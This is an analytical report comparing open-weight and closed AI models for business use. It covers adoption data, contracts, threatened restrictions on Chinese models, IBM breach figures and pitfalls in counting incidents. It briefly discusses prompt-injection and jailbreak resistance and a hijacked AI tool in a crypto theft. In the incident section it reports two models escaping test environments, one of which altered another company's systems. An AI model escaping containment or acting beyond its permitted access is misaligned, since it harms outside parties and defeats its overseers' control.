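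Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report from a venture capital firm, estimates that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year. The report draws on a September survey of about 400 American decision-makers. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that open models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Menlo puts the average price per million tokens at $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

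Among customers of the payments company Ramp that spent money on AI, the share paying for a model-serving platform, the usual way to rent an open-weight model, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. In a Mozilla survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both.

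| What was counted in 2026 | Open-weight result |
|---|---|
| Developers who use any open model (Mozilla) | 79% |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway, August | 56% |
| Tokens to models hosted by Databricks, November | 30.9% |
| Tokens used by American businesses, September (Menlo's estimate) | 19% |
| Ramp customers with AI spending that pay for a model-serving platform, July | 6.1% |
| Business spending on models, September (Menlo's estimate) | 4% |

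All of these rows can be correct at once, because a developer who tries an open model on a laptop counts only in the first. Mozilla also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

Several of these organisations have a stake in the answer. Vercel, Databricks and Mozilla signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, while Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Menlo's low figure and Vercel's high one each suit the company that published it, although their methods differ enough to explain the gap. The figures that cover a period of time all show that the use of open-weight models is growing quickly, but that most of the money still goes to closed ones.

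Gateways and serving platforms mostly record the use of open-weight models that a third party hosts. Much of the measured growth therefore comes from companies that rent these models roughly as they would rent a closed one.

### Price, control and security

Nearly every account of why companies choose open-weight models mentions price. Menlo's report also cites control and less dependence on the leading labs, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Thomson Reuters, for example, has moved some of its document review from Claude to a model it built from Alibaba's Qwen. According to Nolan, its technology chief said in the announcement that specialising a strong open model could produce capable AI at lower cost.

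Few companies seem to use the extra control to change the model. Menlo reported that only 10% of AI developers did further training in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most companies with the weights are therefore unlikely to attempt the kind of training that made Qwen much more resistant to prompt injection, even though they could.

Security matters to buyers, though it is hard to say how much. In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations that changed models gave security and safety as a reason, 44% gave price and 42% performance. Those gaps are too small to rank the reasons, and prices and models have changed a great deal since. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, almost the same as the 27% who named computing costs. People who had given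 up on open models complained more about running them than people who still used them, but were no more likely to complain about cost or compliance.

"Security" can also lead two companies to opposite choices. Morgan, whose company Ollama makes software for running open models, writes that business leaders ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. Someone with those worries may prefer a model on the company's own machines. A marketing executive at the cloud company Vultr predicted that businesses would use open models for sensitive core work, about a fifth of the total, and closed ones for the rest, according to Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*

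According to MIT Sloan, the researcher Frank Nagle gives two reasons a company might choose a closed model. Reliability, regulatory and security concerns may be easier to settle with one, and switching can be expensive for a company that has already built its systems around it. Companies that choose either kind of model may not have asked whether it would follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

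The tests that buyers describe in public mostly measure quality and price. Morgan describes a financial company that compared models on code review and cut its token costs by 30%. Databricks ranks models on its own programming tasks by quality, time and cost, but not by resistance to attack. It is much less clear how many companies test their own applications by attacking them before launch.

In IBM's 2026 study of companies that had suffered a data breach, only 40% used access controls on their AI models and data. Access controls are a simpler precaution than testing a model with several hundred injection attempts, so companies without them probably haven't done that testing either. The companies in the study may, however, be more careless than most.

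### What a contract changes

If the insurer's assistant sends one customer's medical report to another, a contract can't undo the disclosure, but it may determine who pays, who has to investigate and how soon the insurer hears about it.

Cooley warns that companies hosting their own models may have no indemnity from a provider for outputs that are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory, or that infringe copyright. Customers of closed models have to check their contracts to see which of these the provider's indemnity includes. An indemnity for copyright claims, for example, would not help an insurer whose assistant had wrongly told customers that their cellars were covered.

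Contracts usually cap what the supplier will pay. Suppose the insurer pays £60,000 a year for a closed model, the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, and a leak caused by the provider costs the insurer £2 million. The insurer recovers at most £60,000 and bears at least 97% of the loss. With a self-hosted model it would have borne the full £2 million, but that difference is too small to decide between the two options. A higher cap for data breaches would be worth more to the insurer than most of the contract's other clauses.

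Other clauses cover how the service runs from day to day:

- A service commitment promises, for example, that the model will be available 99.9% of the time, which still allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The remedy is often a credit on the next bill. Many contracts also excuse a supplier that a government has ordered to stop.
- An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier or demand an independent report. An insurer that hosts its own model can inspect its own server whenever it likes, but it usually has no right to question the model's developer.
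- Data-processing terms can require the supplier to report a breach within a fixed time. On its own server, the insurer has to notice the breach first.

Downloading a model can also bring obligations. Cooley says a licence may treat internal use differently from a product for customers, so an insurer that moves a staff tool onto its public website should read the licence again. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the custom licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires attribution in large consumer products and a separate agreement for high-revenue resale of access to the model.

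An outside host can offer an indemnity, a service commitment and audit reports for an open-weight model, so the insurer gives these up only if it runs the model without buying support.

### Threatened restrictions on Chinese models

Menlo estimates that 89% of American businesses' spending on open models goes to Chinese models. Kimi alone receives 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American one, receives 7%. A ban on Chinese models would therefore rule out the models that receive most of this spending.

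The US government considered restrictions in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of covertly training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted NVIDIA chips in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. A Moonshot executive had already denied distillation, and several AI researchers doubted that the time between the two models' releases was long enough for distillation on that scale, according to ComplexDiscovery.

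Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reported that the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. By September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

These threats rested on accusations about how Moonshot had made K3, not on measured flaws in the models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for distillation. Cooley similarly notes that governments are considering the origin of foreign models separately from any particular model's quality.

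A rule based on test results would exclude a different set of models than a ban by nationality. CAISI's tests would count heavily against DeepSeek's 2025 models, because agents built on them were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models. But a ban on Chinese models would also exclude GLM-5.2, which resisted every public injection attack CAISI tried, and would allow the French Mistral Large 2, which had the highest multi-turn jailbreak rate in Cisco's two studies.

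Buyers can still reasonably consider where a model comes from. Nobody can certify that a model has no backdoor, and tests can't measure the risk, so a company has to trust the model's developer to some extent. It may trust a developer less if a foreign government could pressure that developer. Origin matters much more for a coding agent with access to passwords than for a model that sorts claims into twelve categories.

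The legal risk is more immediate. ComplexDiscovery explains that sanctions could restrict American companies' dealings with a named developer, while adding the developer to the Entity List would mainly restrict exports to it. MacCarthy argues that the government could enforce a ban through the platforms that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them. Cooley advises companies to check a developer's ownership and any trade restrictions before deploying its model, but does not treat foreign origin as a reason to rule the model out.

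MacCarthy would prefer the government to test open-weight models. The government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes them, even though businesses that use them in ordinary ways face many of the same risks as with closed models. The exclusion gives buyers another reason to do their own testing, though the review's results don't help customers much if the government keeps them secret.

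### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The threat of a ban prompted the open letter that NVIDIA, Microsoft and others published on 24 July. It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

On safety, the letter argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If most businesses depend on a few such models, each one becomes a single point of failure. It also argues that open weights let many more people find weaknesses and build safeguards, and let customers keep control of their data and run a model wherever they need it.

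Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69% of business spending on AI, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 very large companies, also found that a few providers dominate. When the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, every customer lost access on the same evening.

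Open weights protect a company well against the sudden loss of a model, but much less against a weakness that every copy shares. Businesses have also gathered around a few open models, so open weights don't remove the problem of dependence. If Kimi has 61% of the spending on open models, a jailbreak that works on Kimi could affect a large share of open-weight users, and no one can repair all the copies at once.

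Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

Amodei thinks that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of helping with cyberattacks or biological attacks, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable enough model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable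 models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds risk.

Both sides have money at stake, but they disagree less about the choice facing an ordinary business than the publicity suggests. Amodei writes that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The post doesn't address the letter's point about single points of failure, which matters most to the insurer.

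### IBM's breach figures

The best-known attempt to count AI incidents by type of model comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations in 17 industries that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM (2026) announced that more than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, compared with 13% in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

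IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports "similar security incident rates" for open-source models and those from outside vendors. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches*, goes further, writing that the type of model made almost no difference. Among organisations with an AI incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI. Common causes of these incidents included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services.

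IBM concludes that how a company secures a model matters more than which kind it picks. This fits most of the other evidence, but IBM's comparison is only weak support for it. IBM's article gives no figures for the two groups. About 120 organisations had an AI incident. If a quarter of those incidents had involved open-source models, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. IBM also sells security products and publishes open models, and it signed the July letter.

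The groups don't match the distinction between open-weight and closed models either. An open-weight model rented from an outside host could count as a vendor's. It also isn't clear what IBM means by a rate. The 2025 edition gave shares of incidents. According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, 29% involved AI that a vendor supplied as an online service, and 19% involved a vendor's AI installed on the customer's premises. If online services were three times as common as installed systems, each installed system would have been about twice as likely to have an incident.

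IBM's figures on where companies keep their data have the same problem. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, 30% of breaches in 2026 involved data stored on premises, more than any other location, but these breaches cost the least on average, at $4.56 million. The figures cover all kinds of data and systems, most of which have nothing to do with language models. Without knowing how much data companies keep on premises, we can't tell from the 30% whether keeping it there is dangerous.

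IBM's figures on cost are more useful to the insurer. Prompt injection attacks were among the most expensive AI incidents, with an average loss of $5.89 million. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* adds that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Choosing carefully between Qwen and Claude for its assistant would not by itself stop the insurer's staff from pasting claims into an unapproved tool.

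### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, using methods that included sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool.

The tool was Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the theft and the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI. The public accounts don't seem to establish whether the tool ran on an open-weight or a closed model, so the largest loss discussed here can't be used as evidence against either type.

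Even if Binance named the model, that might explain very little about the theft. An investigator would also need to know what the tool was allowed to do, whose credentials it held and whether anyone had to approve its actions. If a hijacked tool could reach valuable systems without a second check, a model more resistant to hijacking would have made the theft less likely but would not have limited how much could be stolen.

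### Thirty incidents and twenty

Suppose a regulator collects reports from 100 companies, each with one AI application. The 80 closed applications had 30 incidents, and the 20 open-weight ones had 20. The open-weight applications averaged one incident each, almost three times the closed applications' average of 0.375, even though closed applications accounted for 60% of all incidents.

That rate may mislead too. Suppose the regulator now asks which companies have a security team.

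| | Closed applications | Open-weight applications |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a security team | 18 incidents in 72 applications | 2 incidents in 8 applications |
| Companies without one | 12 incidents in 8 applications | 18 incidents in 12 applications |
| All companies | 30 incidents in 80 applications | 20 incidents in 20 applications |

Applications had 0.25 incidents each at companies with a security team and 1.5 at companies without one, whether the model was open-weight or closed. Open-weight models looked worse only because more of the companies that chose them had no security team. The opposite could happen with real companies. If banks and hospitals host open-weight models because they have good security staff, those models will look safer than they are for other companies.

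The count also depends on who reports. Suppose that only a quarter of the incidents at closed applications became public, while every incident at an open-weight one did. Closed applications would then have had 120 incidents, or 1.5 each, and open-weight applications 20, or one each, which would reverse the order. If most of the unreported incidents were instead at open-weight applications, the true gap would be wider than the reported one.

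There are reasons to expect both kinds of error. Closed models come from famous companies, so their failures make news, and public incident databases rely heavily on news reports. MacCarthy notes that several of the most disturbing recent cases involved closed models. In one, which Meta disclosed in August, the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model got out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's internal systems. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems. The public knows about these cases because someone was watching the tests and chose to report what happened.

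A small company that hosts its own model may have nobody monitoring the server. If an outsider used the server for a month, the company might never find out, and no provider would alert it. On the other hand, a closed provider can fix a flaw on its own servers before customers learn of it.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one incident. The EchoLeak flaw put every company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot at risk, but it had no known victims, so a database might record one incident, thousands or none. If the same flaw were in software that companies run themselves, each victim could report it separately.

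A fair comparison of open-weight and closed models needs incident records that include which model was involved, who hosted it, what tools it could use and how the attacker got in. It also needs records of similar applications that ran for the same length of time without an incident. IBM's study lacks this second group because it covered only organisations that had suffered a breach.
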